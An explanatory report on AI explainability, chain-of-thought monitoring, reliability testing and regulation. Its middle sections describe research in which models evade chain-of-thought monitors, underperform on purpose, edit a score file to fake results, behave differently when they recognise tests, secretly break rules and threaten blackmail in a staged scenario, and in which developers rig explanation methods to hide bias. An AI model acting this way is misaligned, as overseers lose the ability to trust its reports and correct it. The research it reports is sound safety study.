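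The contributions also depend on the starting figure of 50, which is the average score of some reference group. If the lender compared her with approved applicants instead, and they averaged 65, the contributions would have to sum to −20. Both comparisons are valid, and the lender chooses between them. A regulator would also need to know things that no attribution shows, such as whether the debt figure was correct, whether income stands in for something the lender is not allowed to consider, and whether people who score 45 do default more often.

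### Explanations that conflict or mislead

Shapley values are one of many methods for explaining a prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six of these methods on four datasets and found that they often differed over which inputs mattered most to the same prediction. There is no agreed way to decide which method is right, because they define importance differently. A lender could run several methods and show the applicant whichever explanation looked best.

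A dishonest developer could manipulate the explanations of a model's decisions. Many explanation methods feed the model artificial variations on a real case and observe how the output changes, but these variations tend to differ from data about real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on realistic cases but detected the artificial ones and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations showed the harmless rule.

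*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that a developer can also retrain an existing neural network so that its explanations change drastically while its accuracy barely changes. In the paper's hypothetical example, a lazy developer finds bias in an income-prediction model and hides it this way before a regulator's inspection. The regulator could not detect this without the original model or the training data, which owners typically keep to themselves. These experiments show that the deception is possible, but they don't measure how often companies attempt it. They still give regulators a good reason to submit realistic pairs of cases that differ in one respect and compare the outcomes, instead of relying on the company's explanations.

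### What a language model writes before it acts

Language models can provide a different sort of explanation by writing intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text reads like a person's reasoning. The refund agent might write "no photograph, so the damage is unproven" and then decline the claim. The text affects what follows because each new word depends on the words before it, but something else that does not appear in the text may also have affected the decision.

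*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers look for inconsistencies in behaviour because nobody can directly observe whether a chain of thought is a faithful explanation. For instance, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that instead altered the chain by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts an error into a step, that step probably did not produce the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which models often reached the correct answer despite such changes.

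*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had evidently influenced it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent. In the rest, someone reading the reasoning would have found a plausible argument but no sign that the hint had affected the answer.

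*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) argues, among other things, that a model computes many things in parallel while its text lists one step after another, so the text can hardly be a full record. Reed and colleagues rely on this paper when they warn about plausible explanations. The argument is a convincing objection to using the chain of thought as the official reason for a decision. A regulator who accepted "the damage is unproven" as the retailer's account might be accepting an explanation that the model produced after the decision was made.

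However, the hint tests may exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to catch misbehaviour. The research organisation METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the hints were so simple that models could use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complex enough that models had to reason in writing, their chains of thought nearly always showed the hints being used.

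For this reason, some researchers now measure *monitorability*, which is whether someone reading the chain can detect a particular kind of behaviour. *Lie to Me* notes that this differs from faithfulness, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. A chain that misstates the reason for a refusal could also still contain enough information to alert a supervisor. Monitorability is closer than faithfulness to what control requires, but it may not last. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

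### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely released model, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which another model, the monitor, reads a record of Astra's work on a task and then has to answer a question about it, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding problem. The score combines the share of bad cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. Multiplying the two shares would give 0.72 for a monitor that catches 80 percent of bad cases and clears 90 percent of innocent ones, and zero for a monitor that flags every case.

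Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so, that left out evidence the monitor needed. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. It persisted in a test where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions but the chain contained a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. Chen and colleagues had found the same failure with their hints. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the patient's opinion, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

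Astra can also shape its chain of thought on request. OpenAI asked models to follow rules when writing out their reasoning, such as using only lower case. When the chain of thought was about a thousand tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When a tester told it not to reason about a history question, Astra still answered correctly, but it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, which had no visible connection with the answer.

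The UK's AI Security Institute obtained similar results. It estimated that when the models write no reasoning, Astra can solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol can solve half of those that take people about four minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

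OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave and conceal it. Astra sometimes evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought. Monitors that also saw its actions caught nearly all the sabotage in several tests, but they could not reliably recognise deliberate underperformance, because it looks much like honest failure. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. This limit is less reassuring because Astra can now do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning.

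OpenAI released Astra because other tests found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions, and because it mostly evaded monitoring only when instructed to. In one test, however, merely mentioning the monitor led Astra to write much less, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. If later models continue the trend, OpenAI expects its current monitoring to provide "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

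The cause of the decline is still uncertain. Astra uses a *looped* design, which runs data through the same network layers repeatedly to allow more computation before each word. OpenAI is fairly sure that this did not cause the increased control over the chain of thought. Safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried mainly about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

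### Reading the numbers inside

If the written reasoning becomes less informative, the remaining option is to examine the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, which researchers try to translate into something a person can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this for Anthropic's Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens.

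The lens works out which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Call the state at some layer h. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would alter the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Reading a state then takes one formula:

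lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here W is the table the model already uses to turn its final layer into scores for words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words, many of which the model never writes.

For example, the researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This is better evidence than a chain of thought usually provides, because the researchers changed the supposed reason and the answer changed with it.

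Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports some uses in safety testing of a lens that reads a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.6, asked to improve a system's performance score, edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model entered the false values. In a staged scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always behaved well, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model began writing. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. An evaluator who looked only at the test results would have overestimated how safe the model was.

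The lens misses a great deal, though, since the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills evidently bypass the part that the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-reinforced bad habit might do the same. The lens also produces words without showing how they relate. A reading of "photograph", "missing" and "fraud" from the refund agent would not reveal whether the agent took the missing photograph as proof of fraud or considered and rejected that idea. Some concepts have no single-word name, and some readings make no sense to anyone. The researchers do not claim the lens is sufficient for monitoring.

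Other tools have different weaknesses. A *probe*, a small program trained to detect one concept in a model's internal numbers, finds only concepts that someone thought to look for, and it may detect information that the model holds but does not use. Methods that describe an internal state in full sentences can express more than the lens, but they take more computing and have a greater risk of describing things that aren't there.

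All of these tools require access to the model's internals, which a retailer renting a commercial model normally does not have. The retailer would depend on the developer to run the tools, and so would its regulator unless the law gave the regulator access. The developer could also tamper with the results. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) showed that someone can alter an image-recognition network so that popular methods of interpreting its internals give misleading results, and warned that this could undermine audits that rely on those methods.

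## Can anyone predict what an autonomous system will do?

A retailer that cannot inspect its model's internals can still watch the agent and use that experience to predict what it will do. The retailer might try to predict the exact words of the agent's next reply, whether the agent will settle the next claim correctly, or whether it will ever pay a refund above €200.

Predicting a system's exact words is almost impossible, but few people need to. A beginner cannot predict a strong chess program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program, but can confidently predict that it will win. For control, knowing where a system will succeed, fail or break a limit usually matters more than knowing each action in advance. It is easy to predict whether a system will break a limit when separate software enforces that limit, as with the refund cap, but harder to predict where the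 system will succeed or fail.

### Forecasting results instead of actions

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formalizes this problem with two systems. The *base system* does the work, and the *alt system* forecasts how well the base system will do it. The forecast is a probability, p̂(V | i, s, u), where V is the result (such as "correct" or "incorrect"), i the task, s the base system and u the user. The alt system only needs to learn from past cases which claims the agent tends to get wrong, not how to settle a claim itself.

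The *unpredictability* of the base system is then the average penalty that the best available forecaster still incurs:

unpredictability = min over p̂ in F of E[S(p̂, v)]

Here F is the set of forecasters that someone has the resources to build, v is the outcome, and S is the penalty for a bad forecast. S is often the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

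Suppose the self-driving cars each succeed on 62.5 percent of trips overall, and half of all trips are on winding roads. Car A succeeds on 95 percent of trips on straight roads and 30 percent on winding ones. A forecaster who knows the type of road can therefore forecast 0.95 or 0.30, for an average penalty of about 0.13. Car F has a 62.5 percent chance of success on every road, so the best forecast is always 0.625, and the average penalty is about 0.23.

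How predictable a system is depends on who is forecasting. In the original example, fog explains the failures of a second car, and the failures of two more involve both fog and winding roads. Someone who recorded only the fog would find those two erratic. But some unpredictability remains however good the forecaster is. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the best possible forecast still has a penalty of 0.21.

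Predictability isn't enough, because a car that always crashes is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes finding a *validity envelope*, the largest set of conditions in which the system should perform well enough and forecasts of its performance are accurate enough. If a car succeeds on 95 percent of trips on straight roads but less often elsewhere, its envelope might be straight roads. A car that succeeded on 75 percent of all trips, with no pattern to its failures, could have a better average but would have no conditions in which it was comparably safe. An envelope gives a deployer a basis for setting operating limits.

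The timing of the forecast also matters. Some forecasters run before the base system starts, and others run after it has produced its output. Running later makes the forecast easier, but the forecast is then useful only if something holds the output back until it is ready. That is possible with a draft refund but not with a car's steering.

### Predicting success on a single task

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built forecasters of this kind for 15 language models. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, each running from 0 to "5 or more". OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. For each language model, a statistical program then learned which ratings went with right and wrong answers, allowing for how easy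 each answer was to guess.

The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probabilities and the actual success rates. The figures below are averages weighted towards the more capable models.

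| Where the questions came from | AUROC, from demand ratings | Calibration error, from demand ratings | AUROC, from a language model trained on the question text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

A third forecaster, which used only numerical summaries of the words in each question, fell to an AUROC of 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. Using a benchmark's average score as the forecast gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every question gets the same predicted chance of success.

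The ratings also help explain some failures. The version that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* under the same title describes a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that answers 90.5 percent of one set of mathematics questions correctly and 13.3 percent of another. Its quantitative reasoning ability is 4.5, meaning that it has an even chance of correctly answering a question rated 4.5. A typical question in the easier set is rated 2, and many in the harder set are rated 4 or 5.

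A retailer could use such a forecaster to send the least promising claims to a clerk. But it would miss many failures, and it works less well on unfamiliar material, where a warning would be most useful. The drop was larger for models that reason at length before answering. AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in their question set, especially a shortage of very hard questions, and expect a broader set to help. These models are now old, and they were answering questions, which is simpler to score than an agent's conduct over fifty steps.

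Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the project, describes the method as predicting performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, not accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly, so a forecaster that always predicted success would be 71 percent accurate without being able to distinguish the questions GPT-4o gets right from those it gets wrong.

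### Twelve measures for agents

Agents can fail in more ways than a model that answers questions, because they take many steps and have side effects. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) derives twelve measures of agent reliability from how aviation, nuclear power and similar industries judge reliability.

| Aspect | Measure | What it captures |
| --- | --- | --- |
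| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way |
| | Kinds of action | Whether the attempts use the same sorts of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resources | How much the cost and time vary |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | How much survives when data formats or tool names change |
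| | Wording | How much survives when someone rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | How serious the violations are when they happen |

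The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and catastrophically the other 1 percent.

Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Two agents can both succeed 80 percent of the time across ten tasks and still get different scores. If one always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on the other two, p is always 1 or 0, so (2p − 1)² is 1 for every task and the agent scores 1. If the other has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

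Suppose two agents each decide 80 percent of a retailer's customer claims correctly. One always gets the same two kinds of claim wrong, while the other has a 20 percent chance of getting any claim wrong. They would score the same on an ordinary benchmark, but the retailer could find the two kinds of claim that the first agent gets wrong and give them to a clerk. It could not do this with the second agent, which might refuse one customer on Monday and pay another with an identical claim on Tuesday. The second agent has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of getting the same claim right five times in a row.

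The score also depends on the number of attempts per task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and with so few attempts an agent can look consistent by luck. By their formula, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average after five attempts, and an agent with a 50 percent chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Suppose both agents report 80 percent confidence on every task. Both are perfectly calibrated, since they succeed 80 percent of the time, but their confidence doesn't show which tasks will fail. The squared error is 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, so the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this from 1 so that a higher score is better, which gives each agent a Brier score of 0.84.

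The steady agent could raise its score to 1 by reporting 100 percent on the eight tasks it can do and 0 percent on the other two. No forecast made in advance could raise the erratic agent's score above 0.84. An agent can therefore score a respectable 0.84 without providing any useful warnings, and one that succeeded 95 percent of the time and always reported 95 percent would score about 0.95. Because higher accuracy alone can raise the Brier score, a deployer who wants to know whether an agent can flag its own failures should look at discrimination separately.

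### What 15 models showed

Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling, while τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and cancellations. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

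Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

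Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well. Rephrasing the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a small misreading could lead an agent to run a different web search. Testing an agent with a fixed script can therefore miss failures that occur when customers word their requests differently.

Newer models, particularly Claude, were better calibrated. Discrimination, meaning how well confidence scores separate successes from failures, improved on the airline tasks but stagnated on GAIA, and got worse for some of the most recent models. Even on the airline tasks, skipping low-confidence cases did not noticeably raise most agents' accuracy on the rest. An agent's confidence scores may therefore indicate roughly how often it fails without identifying which cases it fails. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding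 the wrong amount, the kind of mistake a retailer would most want to rule out.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from always succeeding on realistic tasks. This is their response to the objection that reliability will follow automatically as models improve. They acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they tried only one way of equipping the agents for each benchmark, and that a language model judged the safety violations.

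The airline test is also small. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' apparent calibration, since an agent looks overconfident when its correct answer is marked wrong. With so few tasks, small gaps between models may not reflect real differences. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that agents' results vary both across tasks and across attempts, so a lead of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

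### How many trials are enough?

An agent that passes every test may still fail on rare occasions. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln(0.05), or 3. With no failures in n trials, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 3/n.

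A retailer that tests its agent on 10,000 old complaints and finds no mistakes can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the agent handles 50,000 complaints a day, that still allows up to about 15 mistakes a day. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the retailer needs about 30,000 tests without a mistake. If the agent makes one mistake during testing, the number needed rises to roughly 47,000. The tests must also be independent and resemble the real work, so 30,000 slight variations of one complaint would not be enough.

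Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in "Driving to Safety" (2016). Road accidents killed about 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that death rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

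Testing is much more practical for common failures. Reported injuries occur about 70 times as often as deaths, so fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough for the equivalent claim. Large fleets also accumulate miles faster than Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. But a company can collect this evidence only after putting the cars on public roads, and it changes the software while collecting it.

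Aviation has a far stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Demonstrating this by trial alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation engineers therefore also analyse how each part can fail and what would happen next, but developers of language models have no comparable analysis. Such analysis is a strong argument for comprehensibility where failures are rare and catastrophic, because understanding how a system works can replace trials that would take too long to run.

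### Changed conditions, drift and interaction

A failure rate measured in testing applies only to the system and conditions tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that the evidence no longer applies when the model, its data or its tools change. A deployer should record every such change, including apparently minor ones such as a new instruction in the agent's prompt, and test the affected parts again. These changes also call into question any certificate based on earlier tests.

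Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, so testing each one separately might not have revealed the problem.

Conditions can also change while the software stays the same, which engineers call *drift*. The mix of cases may shift, as when the retailer begins selling furniture and receives claims about missing screws. Or the cases may look the same while the right answer changes. A photograph of a broken kettle became much weaker evidence once customers could generate one in seconds. If an agent stores memories of earlier cases, those memories also change how it behaves.

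Multiple agents can fail in ways that tests of a single agent do not reveal. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to check the first, and each misses 1 percent of fraudulent claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 1 fraudulent claim in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If these two did the same, both could miss close to 1 in 100. Pan and colleagues also cite evidence that in some hierarchies of agents, unauthorised actions become more common as tasks pass down through more levels, even when the agents complete more of the work.

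The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how programs that follow simple rules can together produce a surprising result. According to the official American investigation, a fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures at a rate set to 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster. Share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then mostly recovered. The exchange where the futures traded disputed that this one sale was to blame. But if the official account is right, the fund's program worked as instructed, and a test in a calm market would have revealed nothing wrong.

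### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also misleading if a system behaves differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as an unmoving steering wheel, and reduced pollution only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that deception into the software, but language models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

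In September 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research published a study of models that secretly break rules, for example by withholding information from their users. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid such behaviour, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that making a model more aware of being tested reduced its covert actions, while making it less aware increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from better recognition of tests, so the 0.4 percent rate is an unreliable forecast of the model's behaviour in real use.

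Many models can distinguish tests from real use better than chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of earlier conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports related evidence from six models, whose internal activations let a simple probe distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

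A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily act on that knowledge. Li and colleagues measured only how well models recognise tests when asked directly. They treat the result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

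These findings may be compatible, because what a model writes about a test does not reliably show what it has registered internally. The Jacobian lens showed that Claude had registered Anthropic's blackmail scenario as fake, and the test made the model look safer than it was. A test can also exaggerate the danger if a model treats the scenario as a simulation and behaves worse than it would in reality because nobody will be hurt.

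Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Deployers can also check real cases. If a clerk rechecks 300 randomly chosen claims after the agent has decided them and finds no mistakes, the retailer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. The agent cannot tell which claims will be checked, because the clerk chooses them afterwards.

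## What can assessments, certification and audits show?

A clerk who rechecks 300 claims gives the retailer good evidence about its agent, but the regulator has to take the retailer's word for it, because the retailer chose the clerk and can decide whether to publish the result. Governments use several procedures to get evidence that outsiders can rely on. In an *impact assessment*, an organisation works out, before using a system, what harm it might do. *Certification* compares a system with a standard and allows someone to sell or operate it. In an *audit*, an examiner checks a system or an organisation, usually against set criteria. How much any of these proves depends on who supplies the evidence, who checks it, and what happens if the system fails.

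### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions include whether the decision can be reversed and whether the algorithm keeps learning. Staff answer the questions at the start of the design phase and again before launch.

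The risk score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system on one of four levels. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points may first deduct 15 percent from its risk score. Suppose a system for assessing benefit claims has 92 risk points, or 54 percent, which puts it on Level III. A department with 62 mitigation points can reduce that score to 78.2, or 46 percent, which is Level II, but a department with 61 gets no reduction.

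The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to each level, including these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
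| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

In the example, one mitigation point determines whether a human has to make the final decision. Even the highest score doesn't automatically prohibit a system. Staff are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer, so a department can get a safer rating by not finding out the answer to a risk question.

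Some people outside the project check the answers. Since the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), departments must publish the assessment and the findings of the expert review before launch. A named senior official is responsible for the assessment, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences for breaking the rules. But departments are then answering to another part of the same government, so publication matters a great deal. Several years after the directive began in 2019, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments.

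Canada has since published a register of 409 AI systems, which Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed entry by entry in *Bureaucratic Silences*. Departments use 86 percent of the systems internally, and many of these may not need an assessment because they make no administrative decisions. Das and colleagues found that the entries describe technical capabilities but tend to leave out staff discretion, training and handling of uncertainty. They call the result "visibility without contestability" because a reader can learn that a system exists without learning how to challenge it.

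A questionnaire would probably not have stopped Robodebt. The Canadian rules require departments to consult their lawyers from the start, but Australian government lawyers did warn about income averaging. Publishing an assessment might have helped more, because it would have given critics the method and legal reasoning before the first debt notices went out.

### The EU's conformity assessment

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices. A tool that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but an agent that issues refunds for kettles probably would not.

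Most of the duties fall on the developer. Article 9 requires it to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. The developer must test the system against measures and thresholds it sets beforehand, and must judge any remaining risk acceptable. Under Article 11, it must write technical documentation that lets an authority assess whether the system complies. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and the circumstances in which it may cause harm.

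These rules require some comprehensibility and predictability, but neither in a strict form. A neural network that nobody could work through by hand may comply if it comes with instructions for the employer on what a score means and when not to trust it.

Under Article 43, the developer itself checks compliance for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring. It reviews its own documentation and quality controls, signs a declaration, and attaches the CE mark. For biometric systems, an independent certifier must take part unless the developer has fully applied official technical standards. Medical devices and other regulated products go through their existing approval procedures, which often involve such a certifier. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment do not.

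A CE mark on a hiring tool shows that the developer claims to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The claim has some weight, because authorities can later demand the documentation and in some circumstances the source code. According to the National Law Review, fines reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking those rules, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. EU legislators defended self-assessment by arguing that outside certifiers still had little experience with such systems.

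Nobody has yet had to meet these requirements. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Approving a car for particular roads

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary, not the manufacturer, must authorise a self-driving car, after what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test. The car must be able to drive safely and legally with nobody watching the road. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

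The authorisation sets the car's operating limits, so approval for motorways does not cover town centres. It also names a company that must answer for how the car drives, which avoids much of the problem of many hands. The government can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

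Many countries base their vehicle rules on those of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers only systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. In January 2026, a UNECE working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. Because nobody can list every situation such a car will meet, the draft combines track and road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, reporting once the cars are on the road, and a *safety case*.

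A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe one project that used the approach for a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS and the signal may fail. The engineers wanted the drone to retrace its path and land safely after a failure. A much simplified case might go like this:

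1. If the drone loses its signal, it will return without hitting anyone or anything.
2. It will do so if it notices the loss, has stored its route, and detects obstacles that have appeared since it flew in.
3. Laboratory and simulator tests support each of these three conditions.
4. The argument applies only to tunnels at least as wide as those tested, and with no more dust.

A reviewer can challenge any step in the argument. For instance, if the drone uses the same camera to follow its route and to detect obstacles, dust could disable both functions at once, so testing them separately would not be enough. The project looked for such shared causes of failure. An overall score, such as the Canadian one, would not show where the argument was weak.

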